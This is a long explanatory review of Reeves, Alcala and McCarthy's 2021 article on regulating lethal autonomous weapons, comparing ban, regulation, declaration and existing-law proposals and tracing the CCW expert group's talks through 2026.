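# "Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law" by Shane Reeves, Ronald Alcala and Amy McCarthy (2021)

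## The article, its authors and the case for acting early

*Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, by Shane Reeves, Ronald Alcala and Amy McCarthy (2021), is an 18-page law article on why states are unlikely to agree on binding international rules for lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS). Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. They include a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars by itself after someone launches it over an area, but not a missile that a soldier aims at a particular tank. States have never agreed on a definition of LAWS, and the one given here is closest to the US Department of Defense's.

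The article is in the *Southwestern Journal of International Law*, volume 27, number 1, pages 101 to 118. The journal posted it in March 2021, although the page headings are dated 2020. All three authors then taught law at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Reeves, a colonel, was professor and head of the Department of Law. Alcala, a lieutenant colonel, was an assistant professor and academy professor, and McCarthy was an associate professor. They state that the views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of the academy, the Army or the Department of Defense, and that they used only public material. The disclaimer has some bearing on how to read the article because the United States opposes a new treaty and the authors find "strong arguments" for its position that existing law is enough.

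Reeves had already written about autonomous weapons with William Johnson in *The Army Lawyer* in 2014, and a reference to "Reeves on autonomous weapons" may well be to that earlier article. Alcala had co-edited *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2019 Oxford volume listed in a bibliography from the Graduate Institute (2019) in Geneva. Soon after the 2021 article came out, Reeves was confirmed as the academy's next dean, according to the Lieber Institute's *Announcement* (2021). He held that post until June 2026 and now heads the University of Wyoming.

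Searches by title, journal reference and authors' names find no later work that cites the 2021 article. Such searches can miss citations in footnotes, so the article's influence is unknown, but nothing suggests that it was large.

### The law and the negotiations

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how parties may fight a war. Watts (2015) explains in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that it governs weapons in two ways. General principles apply to every weapon, including new ones, without states having to consent again. Specific rules ban or limit particular weapons, and each requires a new agreement between states.

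Two of the general principles come up constantly in the debate about autonomous weapons. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. A commander who wants to shell an ammunition store beside a block of flats must therefore be sure that the store is a military target and that the likely deaths next door don't outweigh what destroying it would achieve. With an autonomous weapon, a person makes these judgments earlier, perhaps hours before the strike, and with less knowledge of what the weapon will meet. Trumbull (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons*, on which Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy rely, holds that people still bear these duties and cannot delegate them to a machine.

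A third principle, the ban on unnecessary suffering, protects soldiers as well as civilians. It goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states condemned arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men". Watts points out that almost every state accepts the principle but few agree on what it forbids. That vagueness is one reason campaigners ask for specific rules.

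Those who want to regulate autonomous weapons usually turn to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its bans and limits are in attached protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, so in practice a single state can block a text that all the others want. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name is made up of state delegates, has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention. In March 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group that "the clock is ticking". When Reeves and his co-authors wrote, the delegates had still not agreed whether autonomous weapons needed new law.

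### What the authors argue

Reeves and colleagues call the prospects of a binding instrument "doubtful" for three groups of reasons. First, states do not share a definition of autonomous weapons. Second, they disagree about what the rules should say, and the major military powers object to having a treaty at all. Third, autonomous weapons have traits that have made states unwilling to accept limits on weapons in the past. Reeves and colleagues devote about seven of the article's eighteen pages to these traits, using a scheme from Watts, who studied the history of weapons law to find what distinguishes the weapons that states have agreed to limit from those they have not.

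The article synthesizes other people's legal scholarship, official documents and news reports, and contains no new data or interviews. Its forecast is cautious. The authors acknowledge that the major powers may change their minds, and they expect that pressure for new law would grow if an army used lethal autonomous weapons unlawfully or an armed group obtained them.

Before discussing the obstacles, the article explains in a short section on timing why the difficulty of reaching agreement is worrying. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy argue that the ability to influence how people use a technology falls sharply once it is cheap and widespread. States have occasionally regulated a weapon before that point, but more often the technology has spread and been used in combat before they could do anything meaningful. The article argues that the cost of AI research still gives states time to act, though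 possibly not much.

Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy give no source for the first step of their argument, that delay makes control harder. It is half of a well-known problem that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2019), applied the problem to autonomous weapons. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, control has become hard. The article leaves out the half about missing evidence, which counts against its case for acting early, or at least against anyone who thinks acting early takes only resolve.

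### Blinding lasers

The authors rely on one example for the second step, blinding lasers, which would permanently destroy the eyesight of enemy soldiers. States banned these weapons in 1995, in the fourth protocol to the CCW, before any army had fielded them. The article covers the case in two sentences and a footnote, which is too little to show why the ban came about.

Sarah Percy and Neil Renic, in *International Affairs* (2025), tell the story at more length in a study of rules that states made before a weapon was first used, or widely used, in battle. Sweden and Switzerland presented a draft resolution against blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, arguing that the weapons caused unnecessary suffering, and then took the matter to the UN General Assembly. They made little progress at first, because most governments did not know that anyone was developing such lasers and took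 them for science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross held a series of expert meetings, and in 1994 it published a pamphlet comparing lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995, sellers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, and much of the indifference went away. The US Department of Defense reversed its position, cancelled its own research programme and supported the negotiations.

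Blinding lasers were also easy to give up. Governments saw little military advantage in them, doctors could not cure the injury, and campaigners could point out that no state still blinded people as a punishment, though many kept the death penalty. Armies could keep the lasers they wanted for measuring distances and guiding weapons to targets, because the United States held out for a ban that covered only intentional blinding and excluded accidental injuries from lasers made for other purposes. This fits the pattern that Reeves and colleagues take from Watts, in which states more readily accept limits on weapons that they have not yet deployed, that give them no great advantage and that cause wounds military doctors cannot treat.

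Autonomous weapons share perhaps one of these features, the early timing. The laser ban covered a single product with a single repugnant effect. Autonomy is a way of operating many different products, from drones to missile defences, and much of its software has civilian uses. The laser ban therefore shows that a weapon can be banned in advance, but it is weaker evidence on whether autonomous weapons can be.

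There are other precedents. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2017) assembled data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and examined the little-known cases of weapons that alter the weather and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. Reeves and colleagues are probably right that early regulation is the exception, but they base this on a few examples from Watts, and a count like Canfil's would have been better evidence.

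### The Islamic State's drones and the cost of computing

They use the Islamic State as their example of failure for the third step. They take it from a 2018 report by Don Rassler for the Combating Terrorism Center, which is also at West Point. The group bought commercial drones, added simple components of its own and used them to drop munitions in Iraq and Syria. In 2017 it carried out from 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month.

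This is good evidence of how fast a technology can spread, but weaker evidence that earlier law would have helped. The drones were remotely piloted, not autonomous, and the group that flew them ignored the law of armed conflict that already bound it. A treaty might have made a difference by obliging states to control the sale of drones and parts, but these drones were consumer goods. If the example supports early regulation, it supports regulation of supply. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy make a similar point later in the article, suggesting that fear of armed groups could make states more willing to agree on rules for sale and transfer.

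The fourth step is that AI research is expensive. It needs very large data centres, so in practice only states and large companies can do it, and states can "theoretically" regulate the companies. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy divide the world into "haves" and "have nots", and count armed groups among the "have nots". As long as this division lasts, states have time to agree on guidelines before the technology reaches everyone.

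The drone example shows a gap in this reasoning. The Islamic State bought drones that others had developed, after the price had already fallen. Similarly, the expense of creating an AI system limits who can do the research, but it does not limit for long who can use the result, because people can copy finished software and run it on much cheaper machines. The difficulty of developing a weapon is therefore a poor guide to how soon it will spread.

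The article is also inconsistent about whether there was still time to act early in 2021. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy first write that nobody has yet fielded "fully automated" LAWS. Eleven pages later they report that several states already own weapons that use AI to select targets, most of them defensive and under human supervision, and they cite the Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out and destroys radars. The US definition of LAWS, which they quote, includes weapons under human supervision, so by that definition some LAWS already existed and it was too late to regulate them in advance. Only under a narrower definition could regulation still have preceded all LAWS. Even weapons that would meet a narrower definition have come closer since 2021. Percy and Renic note that armies, including Ukraine's, now field crude autonomous drones, and they judge that the campaign for a ban in advance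 appears to have failed.

### Does acting early work?

One reply to the whole argument is that acting early need not mean acting as soon as possible. Renic argues in *New Blog post* that states have the best chance of meaningful control at the point of "viability", when they expect a battle-ready version of the weapon soon. The laser campaign bears this out, since nine years of advocacy persuaded few governments until the weapons were on sale. Before a weapon is viable, campaigners have no victims to show, and a state that wants it can dismiss the danger as hypothetical. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the American delegate Alfred Mahan did this with gas shells, which nobody could prove cruel because they had not yet been developed.

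Percy and Renic reply differently, arguing that early rules can be worth having even when they fail. They examine explosive bullets and aerial bombing as well as blinding lasers.

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned small exploding projectiles. It had 19 parties, all European, and at Britain's insistence it applied only to wars among them, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum bullet, which the declaration did not cover because it expands in the body rather than exploding. At The Hague in 1899 the other powers extended the ban to expanding bullets, partly because these resembled exploding ones and partly, it seems, to deprive Britain of a useful weapon. By 1907 Britain had accepted the broader rule, mainly out of concern for its reputation, and the rule still holds.

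Bombing from the air is a harder case. In 1899 several powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now supported an extension because it feared that air power would threaten its navy. Percy and Renic conclude from Britain's reversal that a state that expects a weapon to be powerful may support or oppose regulation, depending on whether it stands to gain or lose from the weapon. The states at The Hague settled for a rule against bombarding undefended towns by any means. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane followed in 1911. A commission of jurists drafted full rules of air warfare in 1923, but the powers never adopted them, and in the Second World War the major powers bombed cities on a vast scale.

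Yet the League of Nations invoked the 1923 draft rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963, and in 1977 states finally wrote binding rules on air attacks against targets on land. Percy and Renic conclude that one should judge an early rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by whether later lawmakers could build on it.

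This changes what Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy's forecast would mean if it came true. They treat a binding agreement as something states either reach in time or miss. If Percy and Renic are right, a failed negotiation can still produce definitions and partly accepted standards that a later one uses. Percy and Renic's evidence is suggestive rather than strong. They chose three cases from a small number, and nobody can know what the later law would have looked like without the earlier attempt in any of them. The 1899 template took 78 years to become law, which left people without its protection while their cities were bombed. States might have written the 1977 rules anyway in response to that bombing.

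## The competing proposals: a ban, regulation, a political declaration or existing law

Whether or not states act early, their main options are a ban, binding rules that stop short of a ban, a political declaration, and no new rules.

A hypothetical example helps show how the proposals differ. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. Like the Harpy, this one targets radars. It searches for two hours over an area that includes the edge of a town, and it strikes without further human approval. It may find the air-defence radar the commander intended to hit, a similar radar parked beside a clinic, or a civilian radar at an airport.

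### A ban

A group of organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 to demand a ban on autonomous weapons. Lewis (2015), in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, opposes a ban but sets out the arguments for one. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, held that a machine would never tell fighters from civilians as well as a soldier can. Where fighters wear no uniform, the difference is often what a person intends. Assessing proportionality is even harder, and campaigners doubt that anyone can build the necessary ethical judgement into a machine.

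Campaigners also argue that nobody would be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's errors, which would make the law a weaker deterrent. A court cannot punish the weapon, the commander may not have foreseen what it would do, and the manufacturer did not choose the target.

The moral objection is that it is wrong to take humans out of the decision to kill, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer, argued in 2014 that both law and ethics require a human to make the decision close to the time of the killing. The radar munition would not meet that requirement, since the commander may have decided two hours earlier. Under a full ban it could fly only if a person approved each dive.

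The radar case is hard for supporters of a ban because a machine can recognise a radar's signal, which makes the argument about distinction weaker than it would be for a weapon that targets people. The argument about proportionality still applies, because a munition that senses only radio signals cannot detect the clinic.

Reeves and colleagues cover the legal objections to relying on existing law in three sentences. The third objection, that the technology is too speculative for anyone to say how the old principles would apply, is not really an argument for a ban. The notes to all three sentences cite Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, who wrote against a ban in 2014. One note also cites a Human Rights Watch report on accountability, and another cites an article by Marco Sassòli, who thinks that machines may be able to assess whether an attack is lawful. Reeves and colleagues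 mention ethical concerns but never examine the moral objection in detail. A reader who relied only on their article would underestimate the case for a ban.

### Existing law is enough

Defenders of existing law distinguish an unlawful weapon from an unlawful use of a lawful one. A soldier who murders civilians with a rifle does not make rifles illegal. In a 2013 reply to the critics, Michael Schmitt used this distinction to argue that autonomous weapons do not in themselves violate the law of armed conflict. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman accept that autonomy raises difficulties but conclude that lawyers can apply the traditional principles to it. Trumbull's point that people keep their legal duties supports the same conclusion.

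Their other main argument is humanitarian. In a 2017 paper to the GGE, the United States claimed that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law by hitting targets more precisely. Machines also feel neither fear nor anger, and they can record what happens on the battlefield. Lewis shares this part of the argument and says the weapons should be judged against the performance of human soldiers, who make mistakes and commit crimes.

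The United States still holds this position. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that nobody has established that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions, and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), outside scholars Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani find two further arguments in US statements to the GGE. One is that fixed standards would handicap armies that obey them against enemies that don't. The other is that commanders, operators and legal advisers remain accountable from a weapon's design to its use.

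Existing law would require the commander, before launching the radar munition, to have grounds to believe that it will strike military radars, to take feasible precautions, and to judge whether the likely civilian harm is excessive. If the munition cannot tell the airport's radar from a military one, the commander should move the search area or use another weapon. But there would be no specific rule on how sure the commander must be, how long the munition may search, or whether someone must be able to call it back.

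That gap is the best reason to doubt that existing law is enough. Lewis points out that a commander in combat may not know what distinction or proportionality requires in a particular case. The precision argument is a reason not to ban weapons that might spare civilians, but it does not show that existing law is enough, because a treaty could allow those weapons and still set conditions for their use.

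National policy fills part of the gap. A US Department of Defense directive requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But a government can change its policy on its own. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently removed this requirement. American delegates were still defending the same standard in Geneva in March, so it is unclear how much the memo changed.

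Mako and Al-Thani, who broadly sympathize with the American view, raise a problem from the war in Gaza. Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators reportedly spent as little as twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the targets it recommended, but it shows that human judgement can become a formality when machines supply targets faster than people can examine them.

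### Binding rules short of a ban

Lewis takes as a model the 1996 protocol on landmines, which is attached to the CCW and limits how armies may use mines without banning them. A landmine, like an autonomous weapon, can kill without further human action once someone has activated it. In both cases the important human decision is where and how to deploy the weapon. The protocol therefore tells commanders what they may do at that point:

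- They must place mines on or against military objectives, and must presume that homes and schools are not military objectives.
- They may not treat several separate military objectives as one.
- The mines must meet technical standards.
- Commanders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and states must punish people who break the rules.

Lewis would make the lawfulness of deploying an autonomous weapon depend on its ability to distinguish targets, the number of civilians nearby, the enemy's behaviour and the degree of human supervision. Other factors include the weather, the size of the warhead and the risk that the weapon strays from its zone. A robotic submarine far from civilians would raise few problems. Lewis suggests that using these weapons in a crowded city should perhaps be illegal until the technology improves.

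The rule against merging objectives would matter most to the commander of the radar munition, who could not draw one large box around the town and treat every radar inside it as a single target. With civilians present, the commander would need better sensors and perhaps an operator able to cancel the attack. If the enemy parked radars next to houses or used decoys, the commander would have to allow for that too.

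The landmine comparison has limits. Whoever lays a mine knows where it will explode, while the commander of a loitering munition knows only the area in which it will strike. However, an army can track and deactivate an autonomous weapon, which makes it less likely than a mine to kill someone years after the war.

Lewis also argues that states are more likely to obey moderate rules than a ban. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing military necessity, but states outside that treaty have generally complied with the 1996 protocol. This shows that large military powers will accept some limits, but it does not show that moderate rules protect civilians better. A study that Lewis cites found high compliance among members of both treaties, and Lewis acknowledges evidence that the ban put pressure on states that never joined it.

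Many of those who once called simply for a ban now support a two-tier proposal, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states to prohibit systems that target people and systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and to subject other systems to positive obligations. Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, similarly called in November 2026 for a prohibition on weapons that target people "by design or in practice" and on systems whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

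The radar munition targets equipment, so it might fall in the regulated tier. But radars have crews, and if the munition regularly killed people near its targets, someone could argue that it targets people in practice. It would also have to meet the requirement of human control.

### Meaningful human control

Almost everyone in the debate says that humans should remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about what that requires. Campaigners want people to have enough control over a weapon to answer for each use of force. Human Rights Watch believes this includes being able to predict and explain the weapon's effects, and it objected when the GGE's chair deleted that language from the rolling text, the evolving draft of elements for an instrument. It would accept the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control".

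The United States accepts neither phrase. In March 2026, according to Mako and Al-Thani, its delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The radar case illustrates the difference. A commander who studies the map, checks the intelligence and launches the munition in good faith has exercised judgement and care, but has had little control if the munition then behaves unpredictably and nobody can stop it.

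Mako and Al-Thani say a rigid standard could force operators to steer weapons manually and slow their response to fast threats. The objection is fair against a rule requiring human approval of every strike, but weaker against the draft, which allows the degree of control to vary with the context.

Whether existing law already requires human control is also disputed. The United States says it does not. In January 2026 Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, noted in its *CCW Report* that the chair had moved human control from the draft's section on existing obligations to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move may make the draft tidier, but it also makes human control look more like a new duty, which fits the American position.

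### What an instrument might contain

Reeves and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin by affirming that the existing law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons. They then list more specific provisions, but do not draft any or say which they favour. The right-hand column applies each provision to the radar munition.

| Possible provision | What it could mean for the radar munition |
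|---|---|
| Legal review before deployment | Government lawyers examine whether it can lawfully attack the radars it is meant for |
| Meaningful human control | People set the type of target, the area and the duration of the search |
| Information for the commander | The commander must know which civilian radars and buildings are in the area |
| Human override | An operator must be able to cancel the dive, which enemy jamming could prevent |
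| Sensor capacity | It may need a camera as well as a radio receiver |
| Accountability | The treaty says who is responsible if it hits the airport |

The article's notes also cite Anderson, Reisner and Waxman as the source for every provision on this list except accountability. That may explain why the list reads as a set of clarifications. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy expect that provisions would have to be based on existing law to attract the most agreement.

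Even the wording on legal review, the least controversial item, is disputed. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) says that states "should" review lethal autonomous weapons "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch wants "in addition to their legal obligations" deleted because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to conduct such reviews.

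### Who answers for a mistake

Lewis answers the accountability objection by arguing that someone has to activate the weapon and set its limits when it is deployed, so in this sense no weapon is fully autonomous. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon with poor targeting software into the middle of a city is as guilty as one who recklessly orders artillery fire on it. Clearer rules would help courts recognise such cases.

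This argument is convincing when the commander knows that the weapon is unsuitable. It is less convincing when the commander has followed the manual and launches a weapon that passed its tests but then attacks the airport. Recklessness falls between these two cases. Reeves and colleagues cite Jens David Ohlin, who argued in 2016 that international law can deal with intentional war crimes committed with autonomous weapons but may not be equipped for crimes that result from recklessness. If he is right, the comparison with reckless artillery fire overstates what the law can now do.

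Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that the user's understanding of how a system works is a key part of that control. This is a reasonable answer to the case of the careful commander, since it is hard to blame people for what they could not have understood. It would not remove every gap in accountability, because people who understand a weapon well can still have accidents with it, as they do with ordinary weapons, and the law does not treat every accidental death in war as a crime.

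### A political declaration

States can also agree on principles without making them binding. When Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy wrote, France and Germany favoured a political declaration that would affirm the importance of human control and guide states in applying the law. Others suggested an expert guide like the Tallinn Manual, but with more involvement by states. That manual explains how international law applies to cyber warfare. The article describes both ideas in a sentence and a footnote and does not assess them.

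The case for non-binding rules is mostly practical. The United States argued in its November 2026 paper that states can adopt them sooner than a treaty and update them as technology and military practice change. Such rules also avoid creating separate legal regimes for countries that ratify a treaty and countries that don't. Lewis notes that these norms can later develop into treaties. The GGE took this approach in 2019, when it adopted eleven guiding principles that the United States helped to draft and has cited ever since.

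Breaking Defense (2023) described an American declaration at The Hague that set out best practices for all military uses of AI, based on Pentagon policies. In 2024 the United States told the UN that the declaration contained ten measures and provided a foundation for international dialogue. It now wants the GGE to spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument. The American position therefore combines two of the options, because it regards existing law as sufficient but would add guidance on how to apply it.

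A declaration might include advice that states test the radar munition realistically and train its operators. A commander who ignored this advice would break no new law, but existing law would still apply. Stop Killer Robots (2026) rejects this option and says it will accept "nothing less" than negotiation of a binding instrument. France and Germany have also moved towards binding rules. In October 2026 they joined other states in calling for a mandate to negotiate them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report.

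### Where the authors stand

Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy come closest to the view that existing law is enough. They see "strong arguments" for it, but these depend on states interpreting and applying the law properly. They do not explain why states would do so, and much of the case for new rules rests on the fear that states won't. They also do not set out the arguments in detail, but refer readers to Trumbull and to Anderson, Reisner and Waxman.

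Apart from their legal opinion, Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy predict in a footnote that the most likely result of attempts at regulation "will be an agreed-upon legal framework", not an outright ban. But in the sentence the footnote is attached to, they write that these attempts may fail altogether. The two statements are consistent if the footnote means only that a framework is more likely than a ban, but still unlikely. The rest of the article supports that reading, since they think it would be difficult to get states even to open negotiations.

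The same footnote cites Lewis for the view that autonomous weapons are suited to regulation, but the article never discusses the landmine model. This is the most serious omission in its treatment of the proposals, because Lewis had already described the kind of framework Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy consider more likely than a ban, and had given reasons why the military powers might accept it.

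## Whether missing definitions and opposition from military powers block a treaty

Reeves and colleagues see two political obstacles to a treaty. They argue that lethal autonomous weapons lack a definition, without which "meaningful regulation will not be possible", and that the strongest military powers are opposed. Negotiators have had five years since the article came out, long enough to see which obstacle mattered more.

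### Three kinds of definition

Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy take their classification of definitions from a 2017 report by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some definitions are based on the role left to the human operator, some on the machine's abilities, and some on the tasks it performs by itself.

Human Rights Watch classifies weapons by the operator's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon uses force only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes. Human Rights Watch calls "out of the loop" weapons fully autonomous, along with "on the loop" weapons whose supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference.

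The table applies the article's five examples to the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone.

| Basis | Who uses it | Wording | Is the Harpy autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | US Department of Defense | Can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" | Yes |
| Human role | Human Rights Watch | Selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction", or with only token supervision | Yes, unless an operator can realistically stop it after launch |
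| Machine's ability | UK Ministry of Defence | "Capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and of acting on that understanding | No, because it only recognises radar signals |
| Task | Red Cross | Has "autonomy in its 'critical functions'", meaning selecting and attacking targets | Yes |
| Task | Switzerland | Carries out tasks governed by the law of armed conflict "in partial or full replacement of a human" | Yes, perhaps along with many simpler guided weapons |

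The British definition was so narrow that hardly any weapon in service in 2018 could have met it. A government that used it could renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The Swiss definition is so broad that even Switzerland conceded it should probably be more specific. Much of the dispute over definitions was therefore also about how many weapons a treaty would affect.

The American definition has barely changed since. When the Department of Defense revised its directive in January 2023, it replaced "human operator" with "operator", but Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person. In Britain, by contrast, a House of Lords committee found in December 2023 that the government had no operational definition of autonomous weapons and urged it to adopt one.

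### The description that states agreed in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a common description of lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25 of its final report. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Such a system is a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". It must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target in a way that results in death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description is close to the American and Red Cross definitions and does not include the British idea that the machine must understand intent.

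The wording changed several times. A provisional version from November 2024, reproduced in Congressional Research Service (2025), covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" targets. By December 2025 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had removed the "and/or", so a system had to do all three to be covered.

Until the final session, the drafts also required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they might well be "operating together". If so, states may have to include sensors and data networks in their legal reviews of weapons. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

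The description also makes an exception for cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). In an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch interprets this as allowing the people attacking to choose a particular group of targets, such as a formation they have identified. Under this interpretation, if they choose only a category and the system picks targets within it, the system still counts as autonomous.

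The description might therefore exclude a Harpy sent after one air-defence battery that staff officers have already located, but it would cover the same drone sent to find any hostile radar in a district. Yet in den Bosch also said that a system's capabilities are what matter, and the drone's are the same on both missions. A treaty would have to settle this, because otherwise an army could avoid the rules by describing its targets more precisely.

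Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 parties to the CCW, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, agreed to the text. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft description "workable and principled" and warned against weakening it. Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded several reservations. It regards the description as merely descriptive and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

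### Obstacle or symptom

The lack of a definition seems to be more a result of disagreement than its cause. Soon after the article appeared, Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the missing definition had hampered the talks. But he also wrote that states had agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force. States could therefore agree on some substantive points before they had agreed on a definition.

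The events of 2026 are stronger evidence. States agreed on a description of the weapons in September, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In the closing hours of the November conference, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", not to the description.

However, states could accept paragraph 25 easily because it created no duties, and they might fight much harder over a definition that decided which of their weapons became illegal. A definition could also leave out important systems. SIPRI notes that the rolling text's description would not cover AI systems that only advise people on targets, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Reeves and colleagues are therefore right that a treaty needs a workable definition. They were too pessimistic about whether states could draft one, although they called the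 disagreement over substance the greater challenge.

### The article's picture of the military powers

Reeves and colleagues report that at least 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. China supported a ban on using them but not on developing them. The United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and Turkey opposed a ban, and the United States, Britain and Russia had not supported negotiating any treaty.

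The figure of 26 states was out of date. It comes from a March 2019 blog post and a November 2018 campaign list. Human Rights Watch's August 2020 survey of countries' positions, which the paper cites two sentences earlier, lists 30. The statement is still technically true because it says "at least", and four more states would not have changed the argument.

The omission of the GGE's eleven guiding principles of 2019 matters more. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy cite the group's 2019 report for its plans for the following year but do not mention the principles annexed to it. The principles were not binding, but the United States and Russia had both accepted them. Without them, the article gives the impression that the group had produced almost nothing.

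Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy argue that the United States will resist limits, citing treaties it has not ratified: the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. This is reasonable evidence about the United States, although the country has accepted narrower rules under the CCW, including those on blinding lasers and landmines. It is weaker evidence about whether a treaty is possible, because other states negotiated the mine and cluster munition bans outside the CCW, and both came into force without the United States, Russia or China. A major power can block a CCW protocol because of the consensus rule, but it cannot stop other states from making a treaty elsewhere, an option the article never considers.

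### From 2021 to the final GGE report

In December 2021, the CCW's sixth review conference kept the group at work but did not tell it to negotiate a treaty. The decision appears in GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. To carry out this task, In den Bosch began the rolling text in 2024.

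Support for negotiations grew while the group worked. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. By September 2026 more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Midway through the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two groups' counts measure slightly different things, since a state can accept a draft as a basis for talks without wanting the result to be binding.

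The UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, voted 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the next resolution by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, with the United States now opposed. The General Assembly text asked CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions to call on the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

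The positions of the three governments that the article groups together have therefore diverged. The United States has hardened its position. Russia's delegate said in September 2026, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that Russia still sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Britain did not vote against the October resolution. At the same September meeting, it welcomed the GGE's report and asked for a new mandate to build on it, but did not say that the result should be binding.

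Besides a definition, the report contains agreed elements on how states should use these weapons. States should keep them under responsible human command, set suitable limits on target type, duration and area, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. But the Red Cross complained that the group had only restated general principles and failed to agree on specific bans. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but did not reach the final text.

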